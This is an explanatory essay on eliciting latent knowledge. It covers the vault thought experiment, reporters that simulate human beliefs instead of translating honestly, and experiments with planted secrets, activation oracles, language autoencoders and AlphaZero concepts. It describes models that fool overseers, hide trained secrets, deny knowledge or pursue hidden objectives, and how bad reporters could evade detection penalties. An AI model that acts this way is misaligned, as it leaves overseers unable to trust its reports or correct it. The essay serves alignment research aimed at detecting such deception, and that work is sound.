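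The hardest case for this plan is manipulation too subtle to notice. For example, suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. True answers to mundane questions wouldn't reveal anything wrong at any point. One proposal is to compare many possible futures in which the person sees different advertisements, all of which would have seemed equally acceptable beforehand. If the person ends up caring about paperclips in only one of these futures, the AI should give that future little weight.

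They also give an example where this rule fails. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and only ordinary air keeps them sane, then sanity is the unusual result and the rule would count against it. They would correct for this by favouring conditions similar to those people are adapted to. The comparison also requires the AI to say what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently, which may be harder than answering questions about one predicted future.

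The authors call these ideas rough and list several assumptions behind them. One is that an AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy while it competes for influence with systems that don't try to. If this put the AI at a serious disadvantage, people would still learn from true answers to mundane questions when they were in danger, but the AI might be too weak to protect them.

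## Training a translator between the model and human concepts

People who have the agent's model still lack c, the map from its trajectories to human ones. Developers could try to train a translator to learn that map. The vault's predictor has to predict what will happen before it can output a video. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the latent variables from that stage to answer questions in plain English. The owner would ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the search would discard any plan for which the reporter answered no.

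A solution must be competitive, and its reporter must never give an answer that the system unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

The obvious way to train a reporter is with questions that people can answer. Developers let a weak AI operate the vault, so people can follow what happens from the commands and the video. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. People label these episodes, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

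The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly about plans that people can't follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already computed most of what the reporter needs, and using those results may be the easiest way to get the labels right.

Unfortunately, the direct translator and the human simulator both match the labels, although the simulator takes only the video and the commands from the predictor. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they answer as follows:

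| What happens | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief swaps it for an obvious fake | no | no | no |
| The camera's memory fails in a way nobody can detect, and a thief takes the diamond | none, because people can't tell | no | yes |

Both reporters fit the first three rows perfectly, so the data favours neither. The owner most needs a truthful answer in the fourth row, but developers can't train on such cases because nobody can label them. If training happens to produce the simulator, the search will again prefer plans that fool people.

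Christiano described a more general version of this problem in 2020. In his version, a model M predicts checkable facts, such as what Alice will say, and an extended model M* also reports what she is thinking. M* needs the extra machinery described earlier.

A rival policy answers every question with whatever M predicts the trainer will like best. M can already make this prediction because the trainer's reaction is a checkable fact. A weak model would do badly at this because its picture of the trainer would be inaccurate. But Christiano thought that by the time models reach human level, the rival policy would probably score at least as well in training as M*.

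A translator could learn to give whatever answers its trainers will like. When trainers prefer answers they already believe, this policy amounts to a human simulator. The general policy is harder to get rid of than the human simulator, because a new check on the answers only changes which answers the trainers will like.

### Harder training questions

Developers could look for episodes where the person labeling them knows more than anyone could learn from the video. For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the episode.

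Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person might think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates this observer would also wrongly answer that the camera is working, while the direct translator would answer correctly.

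However, a person can still understand the operator's trick. A better simulator that imitated someone thorough enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities would also get the answer right. It would fail only when an attack relied on facts that people don't know, as the transistor plan does.

Developers could then try to teach people those facts using AI assistants or imitative generalization, but both methods run into the difficulties described earlier. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case.

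### Penalties that favour the translator

The two reporters give the same answers in training but compute them differently, so a penalty on the computation might separate them. Training would minimise

L(r) + λR(r)

where L(r) is reporter r's error on the labelled questions, R(r) is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the translator and the simulator have the same L, training should favour whichever has the lower R. Developers need an R that is always lower for the translator.

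Complexity is one property that might distinguish the translator from the human simulator. Even to answer one question, the simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Developers could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether a diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need nearly all of the person's world model and reasoning.

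The counterexample is a very large predictor, for which the translator's definitions may become longer than a full account of how people reason, as in the Game of Life example. If the predictor describes the world in terms of solid bodies, it may be fairly easy to specify what counts as a person in the room. It is harder if the predictor uses molecules, and harder still if it uses atoms or fields. Translation can't keep getting more complex indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But Christiano and colleagues thought that translation might already be complex for existing networks.

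A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to work out how a person would see the situation before it answers, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. A bigger predictor computes more of this in advance.

This helps only if reasoning like a person takes a lot of computation. In episodes that people can label, it may take fairly little, and the amount doesn't grow with the size of the predictor. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, a translator that has to consult many of them could take longer than the simulator, even if it does very little with each one.

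Some inferences are hard, such as working out what an encrypted message says. But the predictor may be unable to make them either, in which case the translator gains nothing. The 2021 report leaves open whether developers could build a dataset where the translator's head start is decisive, and treats this as the most hopeful case up to that point.

The third penalty depends on how late the predictor computes the variables that a reporter uses. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that needs the video to answer questions about the diamond looks suspicious. Developers could penalize each reporter based on all the computing that the predictor did to produce the variables the reporter reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computing, or it could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

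For example, suppose the predictor works through the future in order, in 100 steps. At step 40, a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen rips at step 90. The translator can report that the diamond is gone using variables from step 40. The simulator also needs variables from step 90, because what a person will believe depends on whether the screen rips. The translator's penalty is therefore much smaller.

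But a more careful robber defeats this penalty. At step 20, the robber tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and plans to take the diamond at step 40 if nothing goes wrong. At that point, the predictor can't yet predict whether the diamond will disappear, but it can already predict that people will think it is safe.

A bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. In this case it would answer "yes" at step 20, before the translator could answer. It would make no extra errors in training, because in every labelled episode the diamond is safe whenever people think so. If this shortcut ever saves computing time on the training episodes, gradient descent might select for it.

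Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce gibberish in a predictor whose variables meant something else. The simulator reads only the video and the commands, so it would work with many predictors. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects and giving nonsense answers with any other. That description can be short when the predictor is simple, as a model of atoms obeying a few laws might be.

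People could also compare answers across episodes. If two plans are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person would notice it, something is probably wrong. To avoid detection, a bad reporter would have to give answers that look consistent under every comparison people can make. According to the 2021 report, a false but consistent set of answers probably always exists, because otherwise the comparisons alone would establish the truth. Finding such a set might take more computing than answering honestly. The report argues that it might not, but calls this argument "very far from watertight".

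Each of these penalties works against the simulator without ruling it out. The authors found this encouraging. At first they had thought the core of the problem was to find any penalty that favored the translator, but by the end they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or have a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Christiano estimated a 25% chance that, within a year, they would make major progress that changed their whole picture. ARC has since stopped pursuing most of these approaches.

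### Making translation useful for prediction

Under all the penalties, the predictor could still work without the reporter. *ELK Proposal*, a later post, tries to make the predictor depend on translation. The predictor computes for a while, then hands over to a fixed simulation of the person who labels the data. The simulated person thinks about the situation, and the predictor uses the result to finish its prediction.

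An encoder translates the predictor's state into the simulated person's beliefs. Developers hope that the person can help with the prediction only if the encoder translates accurately. The reporter answers a question by reading the person's beliefs after the encoder translates the predictor's final state in the same way. During training, developers vary when the predictor hands the prediction over to the person, so that the encoder can't learn to translate accurately only when the person's help is needed.

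Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, came up with the counterexample. The encoder could show the simulated person footage from extra cameras that don't exist, computed accurately from the predictor's knowledge. In training, this footage would give the person a correct picture of the room and help with the prediction. But some plans would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the person would then believe the diamond was still there. The post's author thought there was a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

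### Reading planted secrets

The counterexamples describe what training could produce, and experiments are needed to find out which outcomes are usual. The experimenters have to know the truth in cases where the model's output doesn't reveal it, so they usually plant a fact or a habit in a language model and test whether some technique can recover it.

An early example is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which Mallen and colleagues studied models trained to answer wrongly in marked contexts. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the probes could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. Also in 2023, Roger and colleagues published tests for measurement tampering, a problem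 closer to the vault's compromised camera.

More recently, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second acts as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third follows encoded instructions, such as a request to reply in Polish, but won't reveal them.

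A smaller model then acted as auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, showed it one exchange, and compared its guesses with and without various tools. Some tools read the secret-keeper's activations. For example, the "logit lens" converts activations from the middle of the network into the words the network would predict if it stopped there.

These tools made the auditor considerably more successful in most settings when the secret-keeper was answering ordinary questions. The researchers also applied the tools to the same model before it had learned the secret, and they gave no benefit except a small one for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the tools were detecting something specific to the secret.

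But a much simpler technique did better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Techniques like this needed no access to the model's activations. They succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but worked less well for the secret word.

The tools that read activations were weaker here because a model that refuses to answer may not need to compute anything with its secret, so the secret may not show up in its activations. The vault is a more favourable case for these tools, since the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form to produce the right picture.

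The way researchers plant a secret can also make it artificially easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This skewed the models' activations towards their secrets and made the tools look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. For the final versions, they mixed in ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret. These secrets still came from a single round of training, and secrets that arise more gradually might be harder to find.

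### Networks that read other networks

Another approach is to train one language model to answer questions about the activations of another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this in a general way:

1. They ran the target model on some text and copied its activations from partway through the network.
2. They added these activations, suitably scaled, to those of a second model at positions marked by placeholder symbols.
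3. They asked the second model a question in English, such as whether the text was positive in tone.

The second model, the oracle, began as a copy of the target. It trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the target's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about the text, or predicted the words just before or after the activations. None of the activations in training came from a model with a planted secret. Training took ten GPU-hours for the smallest open model, so compute isn't much of an obstacle.

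An activation oracle is similar to the 2021 reporter, though it is a separate network. Developers train it on questions with known answers and hope it will generalise to questions without them.

The oracle generalised to some extent. On the secret-word task, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle also matched or beat the best techniques that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

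In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about a hundred invented people, such as their favourite foods. The oracle received activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, so the oracle missed most of the facts these models could produce. But what the models had learned seemed brittle, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

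The oracles did much worse on more realistic tasks. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports tests on a model's reasoning about ordinary problems, in which 49.4% of the oracles' answers were too vague to be useful. Others were confidently wrong. While the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

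Even correct answers can be misleading. Oracles are trained to reconstruct nearby text, so an oracle may recover the words around an activation and answer from those. The researchers call this text inversion. Anyone could answer the same way by reading the transcript. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it may work out an answer without using the activations.

One of their experiments separates these possibilities well. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a fact needed for the solution. They found bits of reasoning that would fit either version, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted the same words into the model's work on both, so that only the model's internal state at that point reflected which problem it was working on. The oracle classified 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones as missing information, and it gave both versions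 the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

Unlike the human simulator, the oracle isn't predicting anyone's beliefs, but it would be just as little use to the vault's owner because its answers depend on what people can already see. The experiment was small and doesn't show that oracles never read anything deeper. The same researchers found that an oracle could detect a slight artificial push towards pirate-related ideas before any change appeared in the model's text.

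The researchers also asked the oracle why a model changed course in its reasoning at about 2,300 places. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and only about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that another model could solve from the preceding text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using a better set of training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the target model wrote itself. It reports that changes to the training data brought "modest but significant improvements" in vagueness and hallucination.

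Training an oracle on the suspect model can make the oracle worse at revealing what that model hides. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained separate oracles on activations from models that each kept one secret word. The oracles developed blind spots for the words their own models were hiding. A probe could still find the word in an oracle's activations, but the oracle gave a different answer, usually with confidence.

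*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests splitting an oracle's two jobs between separate models. One would describe the activations without knowing the question, and the other would answer from the description. People could then inspect the description to see what the answer was based on.

### Descriptions that have to reproduce the activations

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to avoid this requirement. One model turns an activation h into a short text z, and another tries to rebuild h from z alone. They train together to minimise

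E ‖ h − R(z) ‖²

where R is the second model. The text scores well if it carries enough information to reproduce the activation, whether or not a person would believe it. This removes one reason for learning a human simulator, which is that people write the labels.

The formula doesn't guarantee a faithful translation, because it doesn't require z to be readable or to mean the same thing to the second model as it does to a person. The two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discourage this by first training the models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising drift from that starting point. After the training on summaries, the models account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the final versions account for 60% to 80%. The rest may be noise, or it may include things that are hard to express in a short English text.

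The descriptions have helped researchers trace a model's odd behavior to faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages.

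Editing a description can also change what the model does. Given the first line of a couplet about grabbing a carrot, the model was apparently planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and its cheese, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and steered the model in that direction. The rhyme changed to match about half the time. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone because it shows that the description captured something the model was using.

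The descriptions also contain false claims. For example, a description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to be right about the general theme, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

They also gave the method to AI auditors investigating a model that Marks and colleagues had built in 2025 with a hidden objective. Auditors with the descriptions found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than auditors without them. The auditors with descriptions could do this without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour, which earlier auditors had needed.

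*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends caution about evidence of this kind. It cites earlier work showing that a reader could solve existing benchmarks from the conversation alone, and that readers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. A reader is useful only if it reveals something that isn't in the transcript. Tests with planted secrets check for this better than most.

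But experiments with planted secrets test only whether people can get a model to reveal a human concept it already has. They skip the hardest step of the argument, in which a translator has to build such a concept out of unfamiliar parts. "Gold", the user's gender and "reply in Polish" are all things people can already put into words, and the models learned them from data about human life. The auditors know what kind of answer to look for, and the experimenters can score the answer because they chose it. A method that found every such secret might still fail on a model that has no variable for diamonds and represents them only through some enormous pattern of other things.

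### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to explanations that people wouldn't have to understand. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC describes its aim as combining the study of networks' internals with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of English ones. *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic.

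Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Checking the conditions separately takes about three million samples, while seeing a catastrophe in random tests would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing could in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that its estimate never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

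A network that takes 20-bit inputs has about a million possible inputs. If a simple analysis predicts an average output of zero, but the first hundred inputs tested all give 1, someone relying on random tests would guess that the average is 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation of the outputs would estimate about 0.0001, because it has accounted for only a hundred of the million inputs. That estimate is far too cautious for most purposes, but it makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well whenever people test it.

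ARC has made progress on simple cases. One of its algorithms uses the weights of a basic kind of network to estimate the network's average output more efficiently than random testing, at least on average across networks with random weights. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on these methods. But networks with random weights haven't learned anything, and the hard part is explaining what training adds.

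*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use such structure. ARC plans to watch a network throughout training and record the structure as it forms, since it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. If this took as much computation as the training itself, the total would double. ARC considers that a minor drawback, though it stretches the 2021 report's requirement that a solution need only a little more computation.

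Estimating how often a detector reports a catastrophe doesn't solve the vault's original problem either, because a clever enough model might fool the detector. ARC's main idea for dealing with this is mechanistic anomaly detection. When the vault works normally, some process in the predictor leads from a diamond on the pedestal to a picture of one. In the transistor plan, a different process leads to the same picture. An algorithm that could tell the two processes apart could reject the plan without anyone having to find out which variables stand for the diamond.

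This would avoid the need for a translator, but it is only a hope. According to the same 2026 post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the post's author can't explain how it would work. The post lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says its plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that below one half. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that broadly surpasses people makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks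 there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

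## Whether learned models share human concepts, and whether they can be made to

The vault's owner fails to catch the transistor plan because the predictor has no variable that the owner can recognise as the diamond. If capable networks mostly learn concepts that people already have, such a variable exists, and finding it may be no harder than finding a planted secret. The argument would still be correct about models without such a variable, but training would not produce them.

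### Concepts that many learners would find

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the case for shared concepts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He hypothesized that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters at a distance. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of rattling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. Similarly, when balls bounce around in a closed box, their number and total energy stay the same, while chaos erases almost everything else about how they started. Wentworth also hypothesized that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

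This would answer the worry about an AI that saves computation by approximating the world using its own concepts, because the best approximations would be the ones people already use.

Wentworth considered this mainly an empirical claim, but part of it can be studied mathematically. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a translation between two models is certain to exist. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each latent variable must account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

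She has this guarantee if and only if X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine Λ. For example, Λ could be the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable Λ, then Λ is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it too. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Λ can be a function of whichever he picks only if it is a function of each.

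In the vault example, let X₁ be the camera's picture, X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal, and Λ whether the diamond is there. The guarantee requires that X₁ alone be enough to determine Λ, and that X₂ alone be enough too. A convincing fake breaks this condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which each observable may leave a little uncertainty about Λ on average. If one in a hundred reassuring pictures shows a fake, a reassuring picture leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a coin toss. This uncertainty is small, but all of it comes from the fakes, which are the only cases where the owner needs help. A search that selects plans for their reassuring pictures can make fakes common.

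The owner could choose other observables, such as the two halves of the stone, since either half shows what the whole is made of. But the theorem would then apply only if the owner's model predicted both halves as well as the AI's model does.

Natural latent variables don't always exist. Where they do, the theorem shows only that Bob's variable determines Alice's, without giving the function from one to the other. Written out, that function might be as long as the pattern of a million-cell object in the Game of Life, and people might never find it.

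### Networks that resemble one another

Wentworth and Lorell think that shared concepts are, to a large extent, the default in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly picked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers have also found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and have merged networks or grafted part of one onto another.

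They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and text are two projections of the same world, and larger models trained on more varied tasks get closer to representing that world.

One common test gives two networks the same pictures and compares which ones each network places close together. For 1,000 pictures, a researcher might list each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network's latent space, then count how many neighbours the picture's two lists share. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance.

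Chance may explain more of the resemblance than first appeared. Gröger and colleagues challenged the original measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their worry as an expanding space of possible random correlations. For example, if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, two 10-layer networks give 100 comparisons and two 50-layer networks give 2,500. The highest of 2,500 chance similarity scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100, so bigger networks would seem more alike even if they had nothing in common.

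*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the relations between items are still similar across vision and language models after correcting for chance, and generally more similar in more capable models. The similarity is substantially weaker under stricter measures of distance. Two networks may therefore both place a husky closer to a wolf than to a teapot, but differ in how much closer.

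*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge "already overwhelming", and extends this to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. The evidence for convergence is a good reason to doubt that every large network learns its own separate set of concepts. Still, these networks learned largely from photographs, captions and other text that people made, and this shared material may partly explain the convergence.

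Agreement about ordinary pictures also provides little evidence about cases where a picture is misleading. Any network given only photographs will represent a diamond and a perfect fake in nearly the same way. Two such networks could agree completely without helping the vault's owner tell whether the diamond is real.

The vault's predictor would have to do better, because it predicts the results of actions, and some actions reveal a fake. But *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

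### Predicting orbits without gravity

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes an imaginary world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. The network predicts well, and they now want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can't reward correct explanations, because nobody knows the laws of gravity, and rewarding plausible ones would only train the network to sound plausible.

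Flint presumed that the network would have discovered Newtonian mechanics in some sense, since this is "surely the most compact way" to predict the planets far into the future. A commenter doubted this because people had predicted the positions of the stars since ancient times without such a theory.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran something close to Flint's thought experiment. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

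They then tested whether the network relied on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities used in Newton's theory. If it did, it should quickly learn to predict any simple quantity calculated from them. So they fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets, each for a different quantity of this kind, and compared its predictions on other orbits with those of an "oracle" model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly identical states.

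A second test used force. Newton's law for the pull between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and asked for the rest, and its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five didn't mention distance at all. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

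The team also studied Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on a grid. Several kinds of network learned to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves. About 90% of the time, a network's first choice was a legal move, so the networks must have kept track of something about the board. But when the team trained one of these networks further to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, which suggests it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves.

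This is close to what the argument implies for the vault. A predictor needs to represent the diamond only as far as the diamond affects the video, and it may not distinguish between states of the room that the owner would want to tell apart.

But the study tested small networks on narrow tasks. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed an ellipse, and a network could fit the data without the idea of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause of the failure, compares it to the difference between Kepler's description of the ellipses and Newton's explanation of them.

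Poor performance after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Other researchers have used simple probes to read the state of an Othello board from a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues reply that probes may be able to read many different things from a network, and that probing doesn't show which of them the network uses.

Encouragingly, the networks in their Othello experiments whose guesses depended more on the true board were better at learning new tasks about it, such as which player held more tiles along the edges. Training on many tasks may therefore push networks towards the true state of things. But the true state and the human concept can also differ, as in Flint's imagined world, where a network that discovered gravity would be using a concept that nobody else had.

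Flint concluded that developers should not rely on search alone. Machine learning defines a large set of possible programs, then searches it by scoring programs and keeping one that scores well. Flint compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of every shape and another tells it nothing but their grades. Honest explanations and merely plausible ones can get the same grade, so people would have to look inside the program, or design it so that they knew why it worked, as engineers have done with aeroplanes, railways and microwaves.

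Christiano agreed that this record was a reason for hope, but answered that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing, and saw his own job as preparing for the possibility that search would continue to do better. Another commenter said that even a carefully designed AI stops being fully understood once it has read a book, because nobody put the book's ideas in by hand. Flint accepted this, and proposed that people design the basic architecture and leave what the system learns to search. This does not solve the problem for the vault's owner, because the predictor's concepts are among the things it learns.

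### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because people have studied it for centuries and programs still play it far better than people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the program's network represented. Shared data can't explain these correspondences, and they are some of the best evidence for Wentworth's view.

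Other networks may represent human concepts less clearly in their later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied an 18-layer chess network that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead. They tried to detect six concepts in its activations, including the knight outpost (a strong square for a knight). Their best method was about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, not far from guessing.

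The results don't fully support the paper's description of the deeper layers as "alien". The last layers only have to produce a move, so they might drop a concept after using it or store it in a form these tests miss.

AlphaZero does seem to know things that grandmasters don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of these things and teach them to people. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the activations z⁺ along the line it preferred and z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

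v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v is a candidate for a concept that made AlphaZero prefer its plan. They looked for candidates in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve something difficult.

They then filtered the candidates in two stages:

1. **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained on positions that illustrated the candidate. Schut and colleagues checked whether it improved on other such positions, and compared it with a copy that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
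2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v out of patterns from AlphaZero's games, and again out of patterns from human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better, which removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last step. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

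| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six, so the trade looks bad. But White stands better after it because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be lost.

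The result is encouraging because the researchers found these ideas in the network's activations without knowing in advance what to look for. But the experiment was very small, with only four grandmasters and about a hundred answers. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level are less prone to that. A comparison group that trained on random positions would have helped to settle this, but the study had one only for the AI students.

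The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how much is unteachable, because many candidates were probably familiar ideas or descriptions of a single position. The method could also find only concepts that a simple list of numbers can represent, so the grandmasters were never shown any knowledge that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form. Christiano and colleagues worry most about that kind of knowledge.

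The grandmasters also had advantages that the vault's owner lacks. They already shared a board, pieces and rules with AlphaZero, so a new idea only had to combine things they knew. They learned to choose AlphaZero's moves without a description of the concept behind them, and the researchers weren't sure what the puzzles for one concept had in common. That may be enough to play better chess, but an owner who learned to pick the same plans as the vault's AI still wouldn't know whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which is what the owner wants to know.

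### What training on human language changes

Large language models first learn to predict text. They could hardly predict what people write about diamonds, thefts and fakes without something that works like those concepts. So they seem unlikely to be the extreme case, in which a model has no variable for anything people talk about. This probably also helps explain why tools that read activations work as well as they do on secrets planted in models.

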